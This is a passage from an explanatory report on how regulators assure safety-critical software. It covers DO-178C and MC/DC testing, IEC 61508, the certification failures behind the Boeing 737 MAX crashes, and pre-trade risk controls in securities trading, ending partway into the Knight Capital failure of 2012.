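Aviation authorities responded by relying on process assurance, meaning confidence drawn from how developers write and check a program, instead of asking for a software failure rate. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, as conceding that the authority could not fully verify the A320's software. The paper considers the aircraft's reliance on digital flight controls premature.

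The standard for this is DO-178, published by RTCA, an American standards body, and under another number by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The first edition appeared in 1982 and the second in 1985 (Holloway and Graydon, *Explicate ’78*, 2018). A complete rewrite, DO-178B, followed in 1992. The current edition, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and mostly clarifies its predecessor, with supplements on newer programming methods. The 1985 edition set no numerical limit on the probability of software errors, explaining that methods of estimating it were not trustworthy enough. A safety assessment therefore includes failure probabilities for the hardware but not for mistakes in the program. Instead, the program receives a design assurance level (DAL) from A to E, based on the worst effect of its failure.

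The system's designers first carry out the safety assessment, which determines the software's level and requirements. Separate guides cover this assessment (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024, *ML meets aerospace*). The software developer then writes plans for development, checking, version control and quality assurance, and agrees with the authority on how the project will show compliance.

Next, the developer turns the system's requirements into high-level requirements, which state what the program must do. At levels A to C, the developer also writes low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Programmers write the source code, and a compiler converts it into the code that the aircraft's computer runs. At each step, reviewers check that the new version complies with the one before it and is accurate and consistent.

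The developer also keeps records that trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. These records help the developer find missing functions, as well as code that meets no requirement and may do something nobody intended. Design work sometimes adds requirements that come from no earlier document, such as a programmer's decision that the program should ignore a sensor for half a second after start-up. Such a requirement might create a hazard, so the developer must send it back to the people assessing the system's safety.

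Testers write tests from the requirements, using both normal inputs and abnormal ones such as out-of-range values. Some tests have to run on the computer the aircraft will use, since a program can behave differently on other hardware.

The number of objectives depends on the level. The counts below are from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. The coverage requirements, explained in the next subsection, are from Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*.

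| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

The biggest step is from D to C, where the standard first covers the program's internals (its low-level requirements, structure and source code). The higher steps have more to do with who does the checking. Holloway and Graydon found that level B adds seven objectives to those of level C and requires independence for twelve checks that level C already includes, meaning that someone other than the author of the work must do them. Level A adds two more objectives and further independence. The permitted frequency of the failure conditions falls a hundredfold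 at each of these two steps, but no calculation connects the extra checks with that reduction.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

Coverage analysis measures how thoroughly the tests written from the requirements have exercised the code. Level C requires statement coverage, which means that every statement has run at least once. Level B requires decision coverage, which means that every decision has come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

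Suppose that an aircraft should extend its ground spoilers, the panels that destroy the wing's lift after landing, if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the wheels are spinning (B) or the landing gear is carrying weight (C). The decision is A and (B or C). Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: armed | B: wheels spinning | C: weight on gear | Extend? |
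|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Decision coverage needs only tests 1 and 2. If the programmer had forgotten condition C, both would still pass, but test 4 would fail. Left uncaught, the mistake would keep the spoilers shut on a wet runway where the wheels were slow to spin up.

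Tests that achieve MC/DC can still miss errors. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes (A and B) or C. All four tests would still pass, and they would achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. Yet the spoilers would extend whenever the gear carried weight, even if they were not armed. Replacing test 2 with one in which only C is true would reveal the error and still achieve MC/DC with four tests. The effectiveness of MC/DC therefore depends on testers considering what the requirement forbids as well as what it demands.

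According to Holloway, MC/DC was a compromise. The committee that wrote DO-178B wanted developers to explore all the logic of level A software, but a decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations. MC/DC can require as few as 11 tests for the same decision. The idea came from hardware logic testing, and three aircraft programmes had already applied it to software.

If tests derived from the requirements leave some code unexercised, this may also reveal a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that serves no purpose. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, adds that developers can reach MC/DC only if their requirements are nearly as detailed as the code. A new technique that tested code equally well but didn't expose these problems or require such detailed requirements might therefore be a poor substitute.

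### Plant software and trading programs

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard that defines the SILs, also regulates software mainly through how developers produce it. For each level, it grades methods of design, coding and testing as recommended or highly recommended, and the 2010 edition highly recommends MC/DC only at SIL 4. An applicant may justify a different choice. Unlike DO-178C, the standard includes statistical methods. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4.

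However, the standard does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software is reliable enough for its SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd, and know of very few cases in which a developer has done so adequately. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to their 1993 argument and found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following its recommended practices proves.

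Some developers rely on operating history alone. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an existing operating system at SIL 3 because it has run for 100 million hours without failing in the relevant function, more than three times the 30 million hours the simple rule requires. But the rule applies only if future inputs follow the same pattern as past ones, and an operating system may never receive exactly the same long sequence of inputs twice.

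The British nuclear industry has dealt with the problem by limiting how much any plant may rely on software. Guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993 did not let a plant assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers could support that figure with 30,000 failure-free simulated demands, which would take about seven months at ten minutes each. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, had to fail at most once in ten million demands. Under such a limit, a plant can meet that requirement only by adding a separate system that fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and only if the two systems fail independently. This approach suits a reactor because the backup only has to shut it down, whereas a backup for an airliner's flight controls has to fly the aircraft.

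Financial regulators require much less evidence. Since 2018 an EU regulation has required investment firms to test a trading algorithm before first using it or substantially changing it. The firm must use an environment separate from live trading and check that the algorithm behaves as intended, complies with the market's rules and does not contribute to disorderly trading. It must also check that the algorithm communicates properly with each trading venue's systems. Once a year, the firm must stress-test its systems at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. The regulation sets no coverage measure or failure rate, and the firm judges its own results. In the United States, the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA issued guidance on testing in 2015, three years after untested code ruined Knight Capital.

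A firm cannot test a trading program the way an aircraft maker tests a flight computer, because other programs in the market react to its orders. Replaying last month's market orders shows which orders the program would have sent, but not how other traders would have responded.

### The dispute over process assurance

Supporters of DO-178 point to the safety record. Holloway reports that nobody has attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error, and that terrain-warning software has nearly eliminated one of the most common kinds of accident, in which the crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, still find no recorded airliner crash attributed to a failure of software certified under the standard. Because MCAS contributed to two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, this claim now holds only if one counts MCAS as an error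 in the requirements, which the software carried out as written.

The record is still strong evidence that the overall system of certification works. If airliners with such software had flown a billion hours without a crash caused by a programming fault, the arithmetic above would give 95 per cent confidence that such faults cause fewer than three crashes per billion hours. But this rate is an average over many programs, most of them long in service, so it is weaker evidence about a new one. If an observer knows only that a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After 20 successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 22. The formula is too pessimistic for anyone with good independent reasons to trust the method, but critics doubt that anyone has measured such reasons.

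Rushby accepts that no passenger aircraft had crashed because of software error when he wrote, but he doubts that level A software fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. Software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several lesser incidents, and the programs involved had run for far less than a billion hours. He suggests that recent software may fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. This is a rough estimate from a few incidents, and the failures he counts did not all endanger the aircraft equally.

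He also offers a way to connect process evidence with failure rates. Call a program perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Then:

chance of failure ≤ chance that the program is imperfect × chance that an imperfect program fails

Careful development reduces the first factor, and testing puts a limit on the second. Nuclear regulators assume that the program is imperfect and rely on testing, whereas aviation regulators give no credit for testing as a measurement and rely on the development process. If regulators accepted evidence for both factors, the evidence for each could be weaker. Rushby supposes that the extensive testing of whole aircraft already keeps the second factor below one in 1,000. Combined with his estimated failure rate, this would mean that about one level A program in 10,000 is imperfect. He admits that the step from a rate per hour to a probability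 per demand is loose, but the formula explains how more evidence of correctness could mean fewer failures.

DO-178C itself offers little such explanation. When Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the reasoning behind it, they often found no stated reason why a group of objectives should be sufficient. Members of the committee that revised the standard largely agreed that the objectives were needed, but they seldom agreed on why, and they agreed least on why a given objective belonged at a given level. Without those reasons, it is hard to tell which parts of the process produce the good record. Other factors may also contribute to it. Rushby mentions the long experience of the few companies that make aircraft systems and the close attention Boeing and Airbus pay to their suppliers, and he worries that outsourcing has weakened both.

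Some defenders of DO-178B argue that it was right not to ask for evidence of a one-in-a-billion failure rate, since nobody can demonstrate one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected this argument, writing that the limits of proof vary from system to system and that an honest assessment may show only limited grounds for confidence before a system enters service. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes an intermediate position. He argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all, so standards are unlikely to require measurement. A developer who merely follows the standard may then miss a practicable way to reduce risk.

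A further objection is that DO-178C takes the system's requirements as given. Holloway and Graydon observe that if those requirements are bad, following the standard may produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. Rushby concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all flight-software failures come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. Manufacturers do not publish their internal data, so he could count only the faults that caused incidents. His finding is still what one would expect if the standard is good at ensuring that programs match their requirements, since the checks that remove programming errors leave mistaken requirements in place.

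Rushby's example is a program that moves fuel between tanks. The program is correct if it pumps as its requirements specify, but safety depends on the aircraft staying balanced and the engines receiving fuel. He proposes adding a separate monitor that checks those conditions directly in flight and makes other systems disregard the program's commands when the program violates them. Such a monitor can be simple enough that developers can realistically hope to make it perfect. Its designers must still choose the right conditions to check and consider the harm it could do by blocking a program that was working properly.

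## Deciding who checks the evidence: the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has too few engineers to judge all of an applicant's evidence for a large airliner, so it lets manufacturers' own employees make many of the decisions on its behalf, an arrangement called delegation. Delegation became a political issue after two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software that few people at the FAA understood repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

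### Why regulators delegate

An airliner needs a type certificate for its design, a production certificate confirming that the factory can build it repeatedly, and an airworthiness certificate confirming that an individual finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly. For each certificate, the applicant must show that it meets the rules, and someone must then find that it does. American law lets the head of the FAA delegate that finding. As the agency explains in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant may therefore submit its safety assessment to someone other than the FAA. Boeing often submits its assessments to a unit within the company.

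For decades the FAA mainly appointed individual engineers, who worked for the manufacturer but answered to FAA advisers. A 2005 rule let the FAA authorise whole organisations instead, and Boeing received its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2009. Boeing then chose and managed the members of its ODA unit, known as authorised representatives. The unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45. For each project, the FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans at first, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

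The case for delegation is partly about staff and money. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. It is also about expertise, since most people who have spent a career designing flight controls work for manufacturers, which pay better than the government. Many findings are also routine, such as whether seat fabric burns too easily. Federal approval adds little to these, and waiting for it can delay a project. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded that the system was effective and should continue.

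The obvious objection is that Boeing pays the people who judge its work. In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote that report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its conclusions therefore deserve some caution, but much of its evidence, including this survey, comes from Boeing's own files.

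Delegation may also erode the regulator's competence. Engineers who no longer make findings about flight controls get worse at recognising which findings matter, and the FAA needs that skill to decide which ones to keep rather than delegate. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with the Airbus A320neo, which had new, more efficient engines. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher. When the nose is high, the housings of these engines produce lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which tends to push the nose up further. As the aircraft approached a stall, the point at which the wing loses much of its lift, the pilot would have felt the control column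 become lighter. The rules require it to become heavier, to help prevent accidental stalls.

Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) became too high. The 737 measures this angle with a vane on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them on any one flight.

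| Version | When it acted | Trigger | Limit on each activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | Tight turns at high speed | One vane, plus high acceleration | 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement |
| March 2016 redesign | Also at low speed near a stall | One vane | 2.5 degrees at low speed |
| November 2020 repair | As in 2016 | Both vanes, if they agree | One activation per event, which the pilot can always overcome with the column |

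Boeing was selling the MAX on the promise that existing 737 pilots would need no simulator training, and it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did need it. In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. According to the minutes of their meeting, emphasising that MCAS was new might bring a "greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised representatives agreed.

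In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing was not required to report the result, and the House committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew of it told the FAA.

The result came from the original design, and the redesign made MCAS roughly four times as powerful. Flight tests had shown that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 two senior managers approved a version of MCAS for those conditions. It moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second. If the pilot responded in four seconds, the stabiliser would already have moved 1.1 degrees, and by ten seconds it would have moved the full 2.5. If the pilot corrected the movement with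 the electric trim switches and the vane still gave a false reading, MCAS would start again five seconds later.

Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

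Boeing's representatives raised the right questions internally. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In 2016, a representative raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty sensor data. Boeing did not change the design enough to address these concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

### The hazard classification

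The permitted failure rate depended on the severity class Boeing chose. Boeing rated an unintended activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in an extreme turn. Both classes allowed a design that depended on one sensor if the calculated probability was low enough. The *Seattle Times* reported in June 2019 that Boeing had calculated a frequency of once in 223 trillion flight hours for the hazardous case. It got this figure by multiplying the chance of a sensor fault by the very small chance that an airliner would be in such a turn at the time.

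The classification for normal flight assumed that pilots would notice the movement at once, pull back on the column, trim the force away and, if necessary, switch off power to the stabiliser motor. In September 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that Boeing had tested this with its pilots in a simulator, moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement. A real fault would also make the control column vibrate and trigger false warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the test pilots faced a much simpler emergency than an airline crew would.

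By March 2019 airlines had nearly 400 MAXs, and the fleet had probably flown between half a million and a million hours. The limit for a major failure condition would have allowed at least five unintended MCAS activations in that time. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on three flights. The equipment was therefore about as reliable as its classification required, and a more accurate failure rate for the vane would not have exposed the danger.

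### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished left vane to a Lion Air MAX. Investigators later found that it read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told them to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. They landed safely. The captain reported several of the warnings in the maintenance log, but not the stabiliser movement or the use of the switches.

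The next morning a different crew flew the aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and for several minutes the captain trimmed it back up after each activation. He then handed control to the first officer, who used less trim. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for an uncommanded stabiliser movement to their manuals. The order did not name MCAS. In a December risk analysis, the FAA estimated that, without a permanent repair, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency assumed its order would enable crews to cope, so it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

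On 10 March 2019 the left vane of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser, as the FAA's order instructed, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and others grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

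Maintenance and piloting also contributed. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the miscalibrated vane, the incomplete log entry and the crew's handling of the emergency. The NTSB argued that Ethiopia's final report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines near take-off thrust. Neither point clears the design, because Boeing had justified MCAS on the assumption that ordinary crews would respond correctly to a malfunction. Of the three crews who faced one, two crashed, and the third, which landed safely, had an extra pilot.

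### Where the process failed

The simplest error was designing MCAS to rely on only one of the MAX's two vanes. Software that compared them and switched MCAS off when they disagreed would probably have prevented both crashes. But that choice followed from the assumption about pilots. If Boeing had classed an unintended activation as catastrophic, the FAA would not normally have accepted a design in which one sensor could cause it.

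Disclosure to the FAA and to pilots was a separate failure. The FAA did not have Boeing's ten-second result or its internal warnings, and pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The alert meant to warn pilots when the two vanes disagreed did not work on most of the MAXs Boeing delivered. It was part of the certified design, but a software mistake had tied it to an optional display that most airlines did not buy. Boeing discovered this in 2017, and at least one authorised representative knew, but the FAA did not learn of it until after the first crash.

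The FAA's review was weak even where it had information. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported that the FAA had known of MCAS, but that Boeing had presented it in fragments to groups that did not talk to one another and had not updated key documents when the design changed. Nobody at the FAA assessed the system as a whole. The panel thought that if FAA technical staff had been fully aware of the details, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the control column felt to the pilot. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface the pilot moves with the column.

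Delegation clearly contributed to some of the failures of disclosure, since people with a duty to represent the FAA knew things that the agency needed to know. However, the House committee acknowledged that not all of their silences broke FAA rules. It also described a case on the Boeing 787 in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists, who had objected to a change in lightning protection. The FAA had kept that decision for itself, so less delegation would not have helped. Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX's certification complied with the regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate, which seems right.

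### Testing the remedies

Boeing's 2020 repair, summarised in the last row of the table, corrected the design error. The FAA also required simulator training that covered MCAS. The other reforms are aimed at future aircraft, and most come from the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020.

The law now bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. This targets the error in the MAX's safety assessment, which was an assumption of this kind. It follows 2019 recommendations in which the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for the effect of all the alerts a crew would face at once. Since late 2021, the boards that help set training requirements have also had to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, according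 to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. The reform still depends on having a good way to validate assumptions about pilots, which a later section discusses.

For disclosure, the law requires manufacturers to give the FAA five kinds of safety-critical information, even where it has delegated the work:

- details of any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew;
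- details of the autopilot and automatic throttle;
- any failure that the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic;
- any handling quality that would break the rules without software to correct it;
- safety assessments of the automatic systems above and of anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

MCAS would have fallen under at least the first and fourth of these, whatever severity class Boeing had chosen. This matters because a manufacturer that underestimates the severity of a failure could honestly omit it from the third. The law also requires manufacturers to report later changes that would materially alter what they have told the FAA, a requirement that would cover the 2016 redesign.

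The FAA proposed a rule to implement this duty in January 2024. In March 2025, more than four years after the law, it was still relying on an interim notice, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, which states that it does not have the force of law by itself. In it, the FAA asks manufacturers to report a design change once it is more likely than not to go ahead, and observes that they already provide most of this information without labelling it as safety-critical. Labelling would help with the fragmentation that the international panel found, but it cannot reveal a test result that the company withholds.

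Another policy requires the FAA to treat a design change as "major" if it would appreciably affect an airworthiness characteristic. "Major" here describes the size of the change, not the severity of a failure. The policy should stop manufacturers from presenting an important change to flight controls as minor. It is less well suited to MCAS, which Boeing expanded while the MAX was still awaiting approval. The FAA's new project milestones suit that case better, because the agency uses them to check whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. Manufacturers must also list all known new systems and intended changes in one document at the start.

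The FAA uses technical advisory boards to strengthen its own review. Their members are specialists from inside and outside the agency who have not worked on the project. The boards look for features whose failure could be catastrophic, and check whether similar systems have caused trouble on other aircraft and whether the right FAA offices took part. The FAA set up one board for the MAX's recertification and another for the Boeing 777X. Such a board might well have noticed that no office was looking at MCAS as a whole, if it had received up-to-date documents.

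The reforms for delegated staff are more mixed. Since October 2021 FAA employees have had to approve or reject each new member of a manufacturer's design-approval unit. A 2022 policy lets members speak to FAA officials at any time and requires the company to investigate any interference with them, including by its own managers, and report the results. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that its managers could still influence unit members' pay and ranking for lay-offs. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all.

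The slowest remedy is new equipment. With only two angle-of-attack vanes, a computer can detect a disagreement but may not be able to identify the faulty vane. An enhanced angle-of-attack system does this by calculating a third value from other measurements. In 2022 Congress required this system for the MAX, along with a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Both of the crews that crashed had flown with a false stall warning shaking the control column. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), new MAXs must have the equipment one year after the largest model, the 737-10, is certified, and the whole fleet must have it after three years.

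The 737-10 took years to finish. Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reports 976 test flights, which also covered the new angle-of-attack system. The FAA certified the aircraft on 20 October 2026, so the deadlines fall in October 2027 and October 2029, the second 11 years after the Lion Air crash. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, calls it the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. Even so, it does not need a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots to prioritise several warnings at once. The law requires one only for designs submitted from 27 December 2020 onwards, and Boeing had applied earlier.

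### Delegation to Boeing in late 2026

Boeing has kept its ODA throughout, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed it for three years. However, the FAA withdrew Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for finished MAXs in 2019, and for finished 787s in 2022 because of production defects. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks for some aircraft, according to the FAA (2025). The FAA (2026) reports that over the next eight months it saw comparable production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates, and that Boeing has again issued them for all MAXs and 787s since 20 July 2026.

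Alternating weeks was a reasonable way to test whether Boeing's inspectors were more lenient than the FAA's at the last step. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and the last step catches only some defects. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA was issuing every MAX airworthiness certificate when that aircraft left the factory, and its inspectors had not found the problem either. The agency now argues that letting Boeing issue certificates again frees FAA inspectors to look for defects earlier in production, which the Alaska case partly supports.

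None of this shows how well delegation now works for designs, where MCAS went wrong. When the FAA certified the smallest model, the 737-7, in August 2026, it said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA (2026)). It did not say how much it had delegated. Certification took almost a decade, and the FAA required changes to the flight-control software, crew alerts and engine anti-icing system before approving the aircraft. If the FAA had returned to its habits of 2016, it probably would not have required these changes.

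### Outside assessors and self-review

In the process industries, the assessor need not come from the government but should not have done the work being assessed. IEC 61508 requires an assessor who is more independent as the stakes rise, from a separate person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4. IEC 61511 calls for at least one senior, competent person from outside the design team. Specialist firms also certify individual sensors and logic units. Unlike Boeing's representatives, an outside assessor does not depend on the manufacturer for a career, but usually knows the product less well and still depends on the client for the next contract.

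An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much such dependence can matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a trial that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, and measuring smoke is simpler than judging software, but it suggests that regulators could improve private checking considerably, without doing the checks themselves, by controlling who appoints and pays the checker.

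American brokers mostly check their own trading controls. Under the SEC's market-access rule, a broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Regulators may examine the controls later, but nobody outside the firm has to approve them before use. One argument for this arrangement is that brokers risk their own money if their controls are bad, but that risk did not prevent the failure at Knight Capital in 2012. Knight lost more than $460 million through a fault that its controls failed to stop, and the SEC later found both its reviews and its chief executive's certification inadequate. Boeing had even more at stake, and the grounding of the MAX cost it over $20 billion.

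## Limiting what a trading system can do

Since nobody outside the firm has to approve a trading program, regulators rely on limits that apply while it runs. The most important are pre-trade controls, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches a market. If these fail, the firm can use a kill switch to cancel its outstanding orders and stop its trading system from sending more. Knight Capital suffered a ruinous loss in 2012 because it lacked the right checks. Citigroup had many more checks in 2022 but still sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake.

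### The required controls

The main American rule is the SEC's Market Access Rule of November 2010, which applies to any broker that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar electronic venue. In the EU, the main law on securities trading, MiFID II, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective risk controls (Article 17). RTS 6, the regulation that also contains the testing rules described earlier, lists these controls. Britain kept both the requirement and the list when it left the EU.

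The American rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires the checks on price, size, duplication and total exposure to reject orders that fail them. RTS 6 requires automatic blocking for a slightly different set of checks.

| Control | What it does | Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price check | Rejects an order priced too far from the market | Must block | Must block |
| Size check | Rejects an order for too many shares or too much money | Must block | Must block |
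| Duplicate check | Rejects orders that seem to repeat earlier ones | Must block | Not listed, but a strategy must switch off after a set number of repeated executions until a staff member restarts it |
| Credit or capital threshold | Rejects orders that would take a customer's or the firm's total exposure above a set amount | Must block | Must block |
| Message limit | Caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations | Not listed | Must block |
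| Real-time monitoring | Shows staff what the system is doing | Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of trades | The trader and an independent risk team must both watch for disorderly trading |
| Kill switch | Cancels all outstanding orders | Not listed | Firm must have one, and staff decide when to use it |

A broker needs several checks because each misses some errors. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a size check would pass the mistaken one, but a price check would reject it. Each order from a runaway program may have a normal price and size, so only a check across many orders will detect the fault.

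Neither regime specifies how high the limits should be. In the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff leave the amount to the broker's reasonable business judgement, but expect the broker to be able to explain why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. European firms also set their own levels. This is sensible, because a limit that suits a pension fund's broker would severely restrict a large market maker (a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell). However, a firm can have every required control and still be badly protected if it sets its limits too high.

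The two regimes also differ in the trading they cover. The American rule applies to every order a broker sends to an exchange, including those a person types. A floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand may check it manually, but if any electronic system is involved, the checks must be automatic. The rule does not cover ordinary futures contracts, which the CFTC regulates. RTS 6 applies only to algorithmic trading, but ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats a trade as algorithmic if a computer decides the timing, price or quantity of the order, even if a person approves it before it goes out.

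### Why the checks come before the trade

Before 2010, some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's identity without passing through the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked access" when nobody checked the orders. The broker might not know about such orders until after they had traded, and some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

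The SEC calculated that a malfunctioning program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders if nobody noticed for two minutes. The rule therefore banned naked access by requiring automatic checks before every order. The broker must directly and exclusively control its financial checks. It may use software from an exchange or an independent supplier, but not from the customer, and only the broker may adjust the settings.

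Some brokers wanted to count only completed trades towards the exposure threshold, because many fast traders cancel most of their orders before anyone accepts them. The SEC insisted on counting orders as the broker sends them, since a fast program can build up a dangerous exposure before reports of its trades come back. As a compromise, it let brokers discount open orders according to how likely they are to trade, provided that they keep checking the accuracy of the models they use to estimate this.

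The discount is reasonable in normal trading but weakens the protection against a malfunction. If a market maker usually trades on 5 per cent of its orders, its broker might count $100 million of open orders as $5 million of exposure. If a fault made the program offer much better prices, nearly all of those orders could trade, and the exposure would be up to 20 times what the broker had counted. A separate, undiscounted cap on open orders would limit this exposure, but the rule does not require one.

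### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, explains how the router failed.

The New York Stock Exchange was due to launch a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The code identified orders for the programme by a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. Knight had previously used the same flag to switch on a function called Power Peg, which it stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers.

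By 2012 Power Peg was dangerous to run. It had originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if it was switched on.

Knight meant to replace the old code with the new. It installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

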